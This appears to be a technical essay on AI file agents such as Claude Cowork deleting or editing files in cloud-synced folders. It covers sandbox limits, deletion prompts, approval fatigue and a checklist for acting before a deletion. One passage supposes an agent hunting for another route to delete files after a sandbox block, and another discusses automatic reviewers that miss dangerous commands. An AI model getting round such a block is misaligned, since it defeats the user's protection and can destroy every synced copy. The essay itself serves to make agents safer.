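The explanation for the 59 failures is less certain. In one location, files that had appeared in a listing minutes earlier returned "No such file or directory". In another, every file returned "Permission denied". Borrill concludes that macOS had evicted some files between the listing and the hashing, and that the sync software had locked others.

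Eviction may have contributed. Optimise Mac Storage was on, and in one location only files copied during the session were still readable, which is consistent with macOS having evicted older files. But a dataless file keeps its name, and reading it should start a download, so a "no such file" error suggests that something else also went wrong, perhaps in the connection between the Mac and the virtual machine. Borrill had no system logs from the session to show which files macOS evicted or when.

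In an appendix, he also describes a control test meant to rule out the virtual machine as the cause. It used four files copied from iCloud Drive to the virtual machine's own disk. The session listed and hashed them, waited two seconds and hashed them again. All four stayed readable and their hashes didn't change.

In that test, the four files were outside iCloud and also no longer passed through the shared folder that connected the virtual machine to the Mac. The result shows that the hashing commands worked, but not whether iCloud or the shared folder caused the failures. The two-second wait was also short compared with the minutes that passed in the audit.

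A better control would put the same files in an unsynced folder on the Mac and share that folder with the virtual machine in the same way. If those files also became unreadable, the sharing would be at fault, but if only the iCloud files did, iCloud would be the more likely cause. The tester could also check the SF_DATALESS flag on the Mac whenever a read failed.

The paper's two descriptions of the audit don't match either. According to the appendix, 59 of 72 files failed when hashed a second time. But according to the incident log, all 72 were readable, and the failures were among their counterparts in other folders. The appendix also describes the virtual machine's access as read-only, although the log lists copies made during the session. Borrill's commercial interest in a rival design is another reason to want a cleaner test before blaming iCloud for every failure.

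### Who refused the deletions?

In March 2026 Borrill used a Cowork virtual machine to consolidate files in iCloud Drive. The plan was to copy each file, compare hashes and then delete the originals. All 123 copies succeeded with matching hashes, but all 17 deletions failed with the error "Operation not permitted".

Borrill logs the failed deletions as an iCloud failure, although he also says the sandbox forbade them. Cowork's deletion protection is the more likely cause. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the user has to select "Allow" before Claude can permanently delete files. If nobody had done so, the session could have created and copied files while every deletion failed, as Borrill observed. A sync client busy with particular files would more likely have blocked only some deletions.

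Davidov's case also suggests that iCloud doesn't generally prevent Cowork from deleting files, because `rm -rf` worked on a folder that iCloud apparently managed. Agents from other companies can also refuse deletions when no sync client is involved. In *Sandbox mode doesn't allow deleting files in the workspace?*, a user on Google's AI developer forum asks why a sandboxed agent's scripts can't create and delete a file in the user's own workspace.

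Borrill reports that the same three steps worked on a Mac disk outside iCloud. He doesn't say whether that test went through Cowork's virtual machine. If it ran directly on the Mac, it would have bypassed Cowork's protection as well as iCloud.

An earlier incident in the log may have the same explanation. Borrill created a Git repository in an iCloud folder, and the first commit failed because a lock file already existed. Attempts to delete the lock and 23 other files failed with "Operation not permitted", and he blamed the sync software for seizing them. But the errors begin "rm: cannot remove", which is the wording of the Linux command, not the Mac's, so the attempts probably also came from a Linux sandbox. Git normally deletes its temporary lock files, so a sandbox that blocked deletion could have left one behind. Borrill later deleted the folder in the Finder on the Mac.

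This remains an inference. Anthropic says it limits its agents' access with sandboxes and virtual machines, but it doesn't explain in its help pages how Cowork blocks a deletion, and the pages that describe the prompt are from later in 2026. The cause matters because an agent that mistakes a safety block for a sync fault may look for another way to delete the files, when it should stop and ask the user.

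In another incident Borrill describes, Claude created a nine-page PDF in iCloud Drive from a Linux virtual machine. The program that built the PDF ran twice, as it normally does to complete the table of contents. When Borrill opened the file, macOS offered two versions, both marked 12:39 PM. He chose the virtual machine's version, which had the correct table of contents.

Borrill attributes this to two writes within the same second, but the times in the dialog show only the minute. He also presents it as a failure of iCloud's rule that the newest version wins, although macOS kept both versions and prompted him. An agent can avoid most such conflicts by building a file in an unsynced folder and copying only the finished version into iCloud Drive.

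### What a sandbox hides

Cowork originally ran on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the conversation and the tools for reading and writing files ran directly on the device, while shell commands and Claude's code ran in a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine accessed a folder by mounting it, which made the folder appear inside Linux.

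Mounting a folder makes its files available, but it doesn't bring the sync software with them. Most of the checks for syncing work only on the Mac or PC itself:

| Check | From a shell in the Linux virtual machine |
|---|---|
| The file's real path | The mount can leave out the folders above the one the user attached |
| macOS flags and Windows attributes | Linux's file details have no matching fields |
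| Apple's iCloud keys and the Windows Cloud Files API | Not available, because they belong to the other operating system |
| Client status commands | The client runs outside the virtual machine, so they normally fail |
| Markers such as .stfolder | Present only if the user attached the folder that contains them |
| `findmnt` | Shows that the folder is shared from outside, not what syncs it |

*Cannot Run Robot Assistant* includes an error message from when Cowork tried to mount the folder "Documents/Robot Assistant" under the name "Robot Assistant". The message gave the folder's location as /mnt/.virtiofs-root/shared/Documents/Robot Assistant. If someone attaches only the Clients folder from OneDrive, the agent might likewise see a folder called Clients without OneDrive in its path.

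Some failed checks are easy to mistake for a negative result. The Python test for SF_DATALESS reads `st_flags`, which doesn't exist on Linux, so the script stops with an error. If a script catches that error and records "not dataless", the record may be wrong because the test never finished. Similarly, if `dropbox filestatus` isn't installed in the virtual machine, Dropbox may still be syncing the folder on the host Mac.

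Hidden Windows placeholders cause a similar problem for ordinary Windows programs, but those programs can make Windows expose them. No setting inside the Linux machine can restore details the mount doesn't pass on.

An agent's file tools and its shell can also have access to different folders. Anthropic explains that when organisations run Claude Desktop on another company's AI service, a Windows user can attach a folder on a USB stick and the file tools will work there, but shell commands can't reach it because the sandbox won't mount it. A file may therefore exist on the user's disk even if a shell command can't find it.

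Windows coding sessions run without a sandbox, and Anthropic says in the same documentation that the list of permitted folders does not confine their shell commands. Those commands can query OneDrive and read file attributes, but they can also change files well outside the project.

### Cloud sessions since October 2026

Cowork has since moved most of its work from the user's computer to Anthropic's servers. On Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own computers before October 6, 2026 still run locally, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Business customers with existing desktop installations can still use local sessions.

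In a cloud session, the agent and its shell both run on Anthropic's servers. Claude reaches local files through the Claude Desktop app on the user's computer, and the app allows access only to folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* notes that if the app is closed, the session continues but can't reach the computer. In that case, an agent has to treat a local file as unreachable, not deleted.

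The change prevents a script that runs `rm -rf` in the cloud sandbox from directly deleting files in the user's folder. The script deletes files on Anthropic's server, and it can affect the user's folder only if the agent also sends a change through the desktop app.

Claude might read report.docx through the app, work on it in the cloud for an hour and write the result back. If a colleague's edit reached the laptop in the meantime, Claude's version could overwrite it. Claude can guard against this by rereading the file just before writing and checking that its hash hasn't changed since the first read. Anthropic's overview doesn't mention the app making this check.

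When a session ends, Anthropic deletes the cloud sandbox and any working files in it that Claude hasn't delivered to the user. If those files include the saved hash and revision ID for report.docx, the agent can't tell in the next session which copy has changed. The agent should deliver that record to the user or save it somewhere that persists after the session ends.

Reading a file in a cloud session may involve two transfers. If report.docx is online-only, the laptop must download it from OneDrive or iCloud before the desktop app can send its content to Anthropic. A search through a large folder could therefore fill the laptop's disk even though the agent runs in the cloud.

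There are ways to get the missing information to the agent:

- The user can state it. Anthropic lets users attach instructions to a local folder, and these could record that OneDrive syncs the folder and that deletions reach the cloud.
- A local MCP server can check it. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that local ones run with the same permissions as the user's other programs. One of them could run the iCloud or Windows tests on the real path and return the result.
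- The cloud service can supply its own record. The release notes say that since July 2026 Claude's Microsoft 365 connector has been able to create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, as well as search and read them, if administrators allow it.

An agent with the connector can edit the same document through either the connector or the desktop app. If it edits report.docx in OneDrive through the connector and then edits the laptop's old copy through the desktop app, the two edits can conflict. It should choose one route for each file and wait for syncing to finish before using the other.

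### What the deletion prompt covers

Cowork has three approval modes. In Manual mode, Claude pauses for the user to approve actions. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions, and in Skip mode, actions run without review. Anthropic says that Claude asks before permanently deleting files in every mode, including Skip.

In describing the prompt, Anthropic says that the user must select "Allow" but doesn't mention synced folders. It doesn't say whether the prompt identifies a sync client, lists the other devices that would lose the file or gives the recovery period. A user who sees a request to delete report.docx may reasonably think that only the copy on that computer will be deleted.

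The app could detect at least part of this. In the version for other companies' AI services, administrators can include `%OneDrive%` in the list of folders that users may attach, and the app replaces it with the location of the user's OneDrive folder. Anthropic also says the app checks the resolved path, so a symbolic link can't disguise a folder's location. The app could use the same comparison to add "this folder syncs with OneDrive" to a deletion prompt, but the comparison's only documented use is to determine which folders people can attach.

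Administrators can also make a folder read-only for Cowork by setting its mode to `ro`. This protects a synced archive better than a prompt does, because Cowork can't edit or delete anything there. Reading an online-only file can still download it.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the prompt for "permanently deleting" a file also appears when an agent empties a file or moves it out of the sync root. An emptied file still exists, but the sync client will upload the empty version. Moving a file out of the sync root removes the other synced copies. Cowork's usual permission checks also don't apply when Claude controls the mouse and keyboard directly (computer use), although the user has to approve each app first.

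Users can also approve a deletion without knowing enough to judge it. Davidov had allowed Cowork to delete temporary files, and the reports don't establish whether he saw a separate prompt for the photos. In the OneDrive container case, the user had the agent's reasoning on screen and still made the wrong choice. Anthropic has built automatic reviews partly to reduce "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop reading requests when there are too many, but acknowledges that these reviews will sometimes miss a dangerous action.

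Anthropic says it tested Auto mode internally and with outside red teams before making it the default in Claude Code. Its help page gives no results or indication of whether the tests included synced folders. A test that checked only the local disk could easily miss the loss of every copy of a file, since the disk looks the same after `rm` whether the command removed one copy or all of them.

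## A sequence of checks before an edit, move or deletion

Suppose Ana's Windows laptop is nearly full, and she asks an agent to free space by deleting the folder "Video archive" from Documents. File Explorer shows the folder's size as 40 GB. Ana has a personal OneDrive account, and OneDrive has already moved her Documents folder into its sync root, but she doesn't mention this in her request.

The agent can find out what the deletion would do by working through eight steps, with the quick local checks first:

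1. Resolve the path, following links and redirected folders to the place that the command would change.
2. Ask the operating system whether that place is under a sync root or contains one.
3. Look for sync clients that the operating system doesn't know about.
4. Check whether the content is on this disk, without opening any files.
5. Ask the sync client whether it still has changes to upload or download.
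6. If the action can lose data, compare the local files with the cloud service's record.
7. Find out which copies would remain afterwards, and for how long.
8. Act, or ask the user.

Each check returns yes, no or unknown. A timeout, a permission error or a missing command gives "unknown", because the check never finished. In pseudocode:

```
decide(action, path):
    real    = resolve(path, action)                  # 1
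    if real is UNKNOWN: return "stop and report"
    managed = either(os_sync_root(real),             # 2
                     other_client(real))             # 3
    on_disk = content_present(real)                  # 4
    if action is a read:
        return "read" if on_disk is YES
               else "allow for a download"
```

    settled = client_has_finished(real)              # 5
    if action is a small edit:
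        return "wait" if settled is NO
               else "save a copy, then edit"

    if managed is NO: return "act"
    same      = matches_cloud(real)                  # 6
    remaining = copies_left_afterwards(real)         # 7
    if the user has agreed to these consequences:    # 8
        return "check again, then act"
    return "ask"

either(a, b):
    if a or b is YES:     return YES
    if a or b is UNKNOWN: return UNKNOWN
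    return NO
```

The function `either` returns "no" only if both tests return "no". If it returns "yes" or "unknown", the agent asks before deleting anything.

### Finding the real path

Ana said "Documents", which on her laptop is C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents. No link leads there from C:\Users\Ana\Documents, so following links wouldn't find it. The agent has to query Windows for the Documents folder's location.

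Links need separate treatment. Suppose Ana also has C:\Work\footage, a junction (a Windows link from one folder to another) that leads to Video archive. Editing a file through the junction changes the file in OneDrive, and so does deleting one. But deleting the junction itself removes only the link. The agent should therefore follow every link in the path when it reads or edits, but leave the last part alone when it deletes or moves the link:

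```
import os

def resolve(path, action):
    if action in ("delete", "move"):
        folder, name = os.path.split(path)
        return os.path.join(os.path.realpath(folder, strict=True), name)
    return os.path.realpath(path, strict=True)
```

With `strict=True`, Python raises an error if a folder in the path is missing, and the agent should record the result as "unknown". Without it, Python returns a partly resolved path that looks like a fully resolved one.

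Cloud placeholders have reparse points, as links do, but they don't point to another path. Vinschen notes that Windows uses a "name surrogate" bit in the reparse tag to mark entries that stand for something else, and doesn't set this bit in cloud tags. A program that resolves links should test the bit and leave placeholders as they are.

### Sync roots above and below the folder

The Windows folder-level test succeeds for Video archive, so OneDrive manages that location. The test would fail for C:\Users\Ana, which isn't inside a sync root, but deleting that folder would also delete the OneDrive folder inside it. Before a recursive deletion or move, the agent should also get the list of sync roots and check whether any are inside the target.

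The agent then reads the settings of clients that don't register with Windows, such as Syncthing. It can return "no" for the clients it knows how to find, provided it could read the locations of their settings. If a sandbox hides those locations, it returns "unknown". On Ana's laptop, it finds no other client.

A file or folder inside the sync root may not have a cloud copy. Microsoft announced in *RM567470* (2026), a July roadmap entry, that OneDrive users would be able to exclude whole folders from syncing, such as those containing developer tools. The feature was rolling out by August 13. Excluded folders stay on the device, so deleting one can destroy the only copy, and it won't be in OneDrive's recycle bin.

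Single files can be exceptions too. According to Microsoft's *MC1457838* (2026), business users can now exclude files themselves unless an administrator prevents it. Since October 5, OneDrive has also excluded new .db-wal files (temporary database files), but it still syncs the ones it was syncing before. One folder can therefore contain both synced and unsynced .db-wal files. An agent that waits for an excluded file to upload will wait forever, so it needs a time limit.

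### How much of the 40 GB is on the disk

Windows marks files whose content is missing with the RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS attribute. This script adds up the sizes without opening any files:

```
$dir   = Join-Path ([Environment]::GetFolderPath('MyDocuments')) 'Video archive'
$files = Get-ChildItem $dir -Recurse -File -Force
$cloud = $files | Where-Object { [int]$_.Attributes -band 0x00400000 }
'{0:N1} GB listed'      -f (($files | Measure-Object Length -Sum).Sum / 1GB)
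'{0:N1} GB online-only' -f (($cloud | Measure-Object Length -Sum).Sum / 1GB)
```

On Ana's laptop it prints:

```
40.0 GB listed
37.0 GB online-only
```

The folder has 212 videos, of which 198 are online-only. The other 14 take up 3 GB on disk, so deleting all 40 GB would free at most 3 GB. Deleting dataless files on a Mac can also free less space than their listed size.

On Windows, a program that has to open a file to inspect it can pass the option FILE_OPEN_NO_RECALL. Vinschen was adding this option throughout Cygwin to stop unwanted OneDrive downloads. Another contributor suggested requesting access only to a file's attributes when the program doesn't need the file's data.

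### How backup programs use the same test

Backup programs read every file, which can force online-only files to download. restic, an open-source backup program, added an option to skip these files on Windows in version 0.18.0 (restic, 2025). Version 0.19.0 extended the option, `--exclude-cloud-files`, to the Mac (restic, 2026). Before that, restic forced a full download of such files on the Mac, according to the changelog reproduced in Releasebot's *restic Release Notes* (2026). The option prevents this only on macOS Sonoma and later.

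The Mac test in restic's source code checks one flag, SF_DATALESS. It returns true or false, or an error if it can't read the file's attributes, so a failed check can't be mistaken for a file whose content is on the disk. An earlier attempt to handle Windows placeholders ran into the problem of telling them apart from links. In the bug report *Windows - Reparse points / cloud files*, a user described logs filled with errors from cloud files. Someone replied that restic couldn't skip everything that isn't a regular file, because it has to back up symbolic links.

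According to its help page, *Backing up dataless files*, the commercial backup program Arq lets users choose whether to log an error for each online-only file, skip the files without a message, or download them and back them up. Before downloading a file, Arq compares its size, modification date and other metadata with the record of the previous backup. If they match, Arq reuses the content it already has. The first backup of Ana's folder would download 37 GB, and later ones would download only the videos that had changed.

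Arq tries to limit the side effects of downloading. On Windows, it skips a file if the download would leave less than a set amount of free space, 10 GB by default. On a Mac, it removes the downloaded content after the backup. According to Arq, Windows has no API for this, so Arq relies on the sync client to clean up there, although `attrib +u` can request the removal for OneDrive files. Arq also requires the user to be logged in, because the sync clients run in the user's session. An agent working overnight on a laptop at its login screen would have the same problem.

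A program without any such test can do a lot of work for nothing. The issue *macOS: handle dataless (cloud-only) files*, which notes that iCloud syncs Documents and Desktop by default for many Mac users, describes what version 0.14.1 of the backup program vykar did with online-only files:

1. vykar opened an online-only file, and macOS began to download it.
2. The file's details changed while the content arrived.
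3. vykar concluded that someone was editing the file and skipped it.

Every backup therefore downloaded files and then failed to save them. The reporter reproduced this on Documents and Desktop folders containing 36,624 files, about 96 GB. The log had hundreds to thousands of warnings, so not all of the files failed. The warning text, "file changed during read", did not indicate the cause.

The reporter proposed that vykar check SF_DATALESS first and, like Arq, reuse the previous backup's content if the file's details still matched. For users who want downloads, the reporter proposed that the program should afterwards evict only files that it downloaded itself and that nobody has edited since. Otherwise, it could remove a file that the user wanted to keep on the Mac. This rule suits agents too.

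All these tests check whether a file's content is present locally, which is enough for a program that only reads. In Ana's folder, restic's option would skip 198 videos and copy 14. An agent that used the same test before deleting would mistake the 14 for ordinary local files. If it deleted them, OneDrive would delete their cloud copies too.

### Pending changes and the cloud's record

OneDrive has marked 13 of the 14 downloaded videos as in sync. The exception is final-cut.mp4 (0.4 GB). Ana edited it this morning, and the upload may not have finished.

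The agent has no access token for Ana's OneDrive, so it can't look up the cloud's revision IDs or hashes. The comparison returns "unknown" for every file. How much this matters depends on what the agent does next:

| File | Remove the local content | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 13 videos in sync | Loses nothing, because the cloud has this version or a later one | Could delete a later version that the laptop has never had |
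| final-cut.mp4 | Could lose this morning's edit | Could lose this morning's edit and the cloud's older version |

The agent can therefore free up the space used by the 13 videos without a comparison, but it needs one before deleting them. If it had a token, it could make the deletion conditional on the version it had checked.

### What someone could still recover

The services' standard recovery periods below come from Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*, Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* and the help pages of Google and Dropbox.

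| Service | Time to recover a deleted file | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| OneDrive, personal | 30 days | Someone empties the recycle bin |
| OneDrive, work or school | 93 days | An administrator changes the setting |
| iCloud Drive | 30 days | Someone removes the file permanently |
| Google Drive | 30 days | Someone empties the trash |
| Dropbox Basic, Plus and Family | 30 days | Someone deletes the file permanently |
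| Dropbox Professional, Standard and Essentials | 180 days | The same, or a company's data disposal policy |
| Dropbox Advanced, Enterprise and Education | 365 days | The same, or a company's data disposal policy |

Apple's 30-day recovery period applies whichever device the user deleted the file from. Google counts files in the trash towards the user's storage, so someone who deletes files because Google Drive is full may be tempted to empty the trash immediately.

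The size of a deletion can also affect how long the files stay recoverable. Microsoft has warned that when a personal account's recycle bin is full, OneDrive deletes the oldest items after three days. Microsoft's current recovery page doesn't repeat the warning, but an agent about to put 40 GB in the bin shouldn't promise the user the full 30 days.

The laptop's own Recycle Bin is a poor substitute. Deleted online-only files never appear there, so it could hold at most 14 of Ana's 212 videos. Those 14 would still take up 3 GB until someone emptied the bin. If the agent used a command that bypasses the Recycle Bin, the bin would hold none of the videos.

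When someone deleted a OneDrive file on the web or on another device, the client on each computer with a downloaded copy used to move that copy to the local bin, which incidentally preserved a spare. According to Microsoft's *MC1269861* (2026), this was due to end in May 2026, with no way to opt out. The client now removes the copy from the disk, and the file can be recovered only from the web recycle bin. Office 365 for IT Pros' *OneDrive Sync Client Changes How It Processes Deleted Files* (2026) describes a drawback of the old behaviour. Restoring a file on the web left a copy in the local bin that was no longer connected to the restored file. The change avoids this, but if the agent deletes Video archive on Ana's laptop, her desktop PC no longer keeps a spare copy.

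Someone who loses a shared OneDrive folder that belongs to another person can't restore it. If people with access delete the contents, the deleted files go to the owner's recycle bin, which also records who deleted each one. Microsoft's *A file that was synchronized in SharePoint Online or OneDrive for Business* recommends checking that record when files vanish, because a local program has often removed them. The record shows only the account, so an agent's deletions would appear under Ana's name.

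A separate backup could outlast all these periods, but only if it contains the files, and many backups omit online-only ones. Time Machine can't back up dataless files, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Time Machine backs up iCloud Drive in Sonoma* (2024). IBM's backup client fails on online-only OneDrive files when it reads from a Windows snapshot, which IBM lists as a permanent restriction. In *Handling of Offline files in long-term backups*, a Duplicati user is told that the program treats such files as deleted if they are left out. A backup that holds a video today might therefore remove it later under its rules for deleted files.

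The agent should list the files in the latest backup and look for some of the 198 online-only videos, rather than rely on being told that a backup exists. Until a fix in July 2026, restic could create an empty snapshot when it couldn't access the folder it was meant to back up.

### What "unknown" costs

The agent on Ana's laptop established that OneDrive manages the folder. Suppose it had run in a Linux sandbox instead, with a folder called Video archive and no sign of where it came from. These invented numbers show why it should still ask before deleting:

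- There is a 20% chance that a sync client manages the folder.
- If one does, there is a 50% chance that Ana wants to keep the cloud copies.
- If she does, there is a 10% chance that she notices the loss only after the bin has emptied.
- Replacing the videos would take 40 hours, and restoring them from the bin would take one.
- Answering a question takes one minute.

The expected cost of deleting without asking is:

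```
0.20 × 0.50 × (0.10 × 40 hours + 0.90 × 1 hour) = 0.49 hours
```

Deleting without asking would lose about 29 minutes on average, while asking takes one minute. With the other numbers unchanged, deleting without asking is better only if the chance that the path is sync-managed is below about 0.7%. An agent that can't see the sync client has no grounds for being that confident that the path isn't synced.

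For a small edit, suppose the chance of sync management is still 20%, the chance that the edit then causes a conflict is 2%, and a conflict takes half an hour to sort out. The expected loss is about seven seconds, so asking Ana would waste her time. The agent can save a copy of the old version outside the folder and make the edit.

### When people stop reading warnings

This calculation assumes that Ana reads the question, and there is good evidence that people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about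 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither easily explains the drop over a session.

If Ana caught the problem 13.6% of the time, the question in the sandbox example would save about four minutes on average. At 5%, it would save about a minute and a half, barely more than the minute it takes. If the chance of sync management were 2% instead of 20%, a question with the 13.6% rate would save only 24 seconds and still take a minute. Asking about everything is therefore a bad policy, even before counting how each needless question makes the next one less effective.

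OneDrive's own warning has the same weakness. Users will probably forget it within a couple of weeks of seeing it, according to Practical 365's *First Time Delete Warning*.

The remedy is to ask fewer, more specific questions. The local checks settle most unknowns without interrupting Ana. For the rest, she should get one question about the folder before the work starts, rather than 212 about its files. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently read it.

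An automatic reviewer could use the sync checks too. Anthropic's reviewer receives the state of a Git repository before it judges a command that could discard uncommitted work. It could receive the result of the sync-root test before a deletion in the same way.

### Checks that smaller actions can skip

| Action | What to check | Why the rest can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Read one file | Real path, content on disk | Reading changes no other copy |
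| Search a large folder | The same, for every file | The main risk is a mass download |
| Correct a typo | Real path, sync management, content on disk, pending changes | A saved copy can undo the edit |
| Move a file within one sync root | Real path and sync root at both ends, pending changes | The file stays in the same cloud account |
| Replace a file's whole content | Everything | The old text may be newer elsewhere |
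| Delete a file or move it out of the sync root | Everything | The other copies will go too |

If a read has to use the latest version, for instance to summarise a contract, the agent should check for pending changes as well.

### The question for Ana

Ana wants space on the laptop. Deleting the folder would free 3 GB and remove 40 GB of video from everywhere else. Making the 14 downloaded videos online-only would free the same 3 GB and delete nothing. The agent could ask:

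> Video archive is in OneDrive, so deleting it here would also delete the videos from OneDrive and your other devices. It would free only about 3 GB, because the other 37 GB isn't stored on this laptop. I can free the same 3 GB and keep all the videos in OneDrive, but you'd need an internet connection to watch them. Shall I do that, and then look for other large files?

The first sentence gives the consequence that Ana is least likely to expect. The question doesn't mention placeholders, attributes or sync roots, and a quick "yes" leads to the safe action. With a prompt such as "Delete Video archive (40 GB)?", Ana would say "yes" just as quickly and lose the videos.

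If Ana agrees, the agent checks the 14 files again. It skips any that she has pinned, since she chose to keep those on the laptop, and runs `attrib +u` on each of the 13 that are in sync. It waits for final-cut.mp4 to upload before running the command on that file. Then it confirms that RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS is set on each file and measures the free space. When it looks for other large files, it should count only content that is on the disk, or it will suggest another folder that is mostly online-only.

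If Ana wants the videos gone everywhere, the agent can delete them after telling her how long OneDrive keeps deleted files. If she wants them out of OneDrive but not lost, she needs another disk with 40 GB free. The agent would have to download the videos in batches that fit on the laptop, copy each batch to that disk and compare the hashes before it deleted anything from OneDrive.
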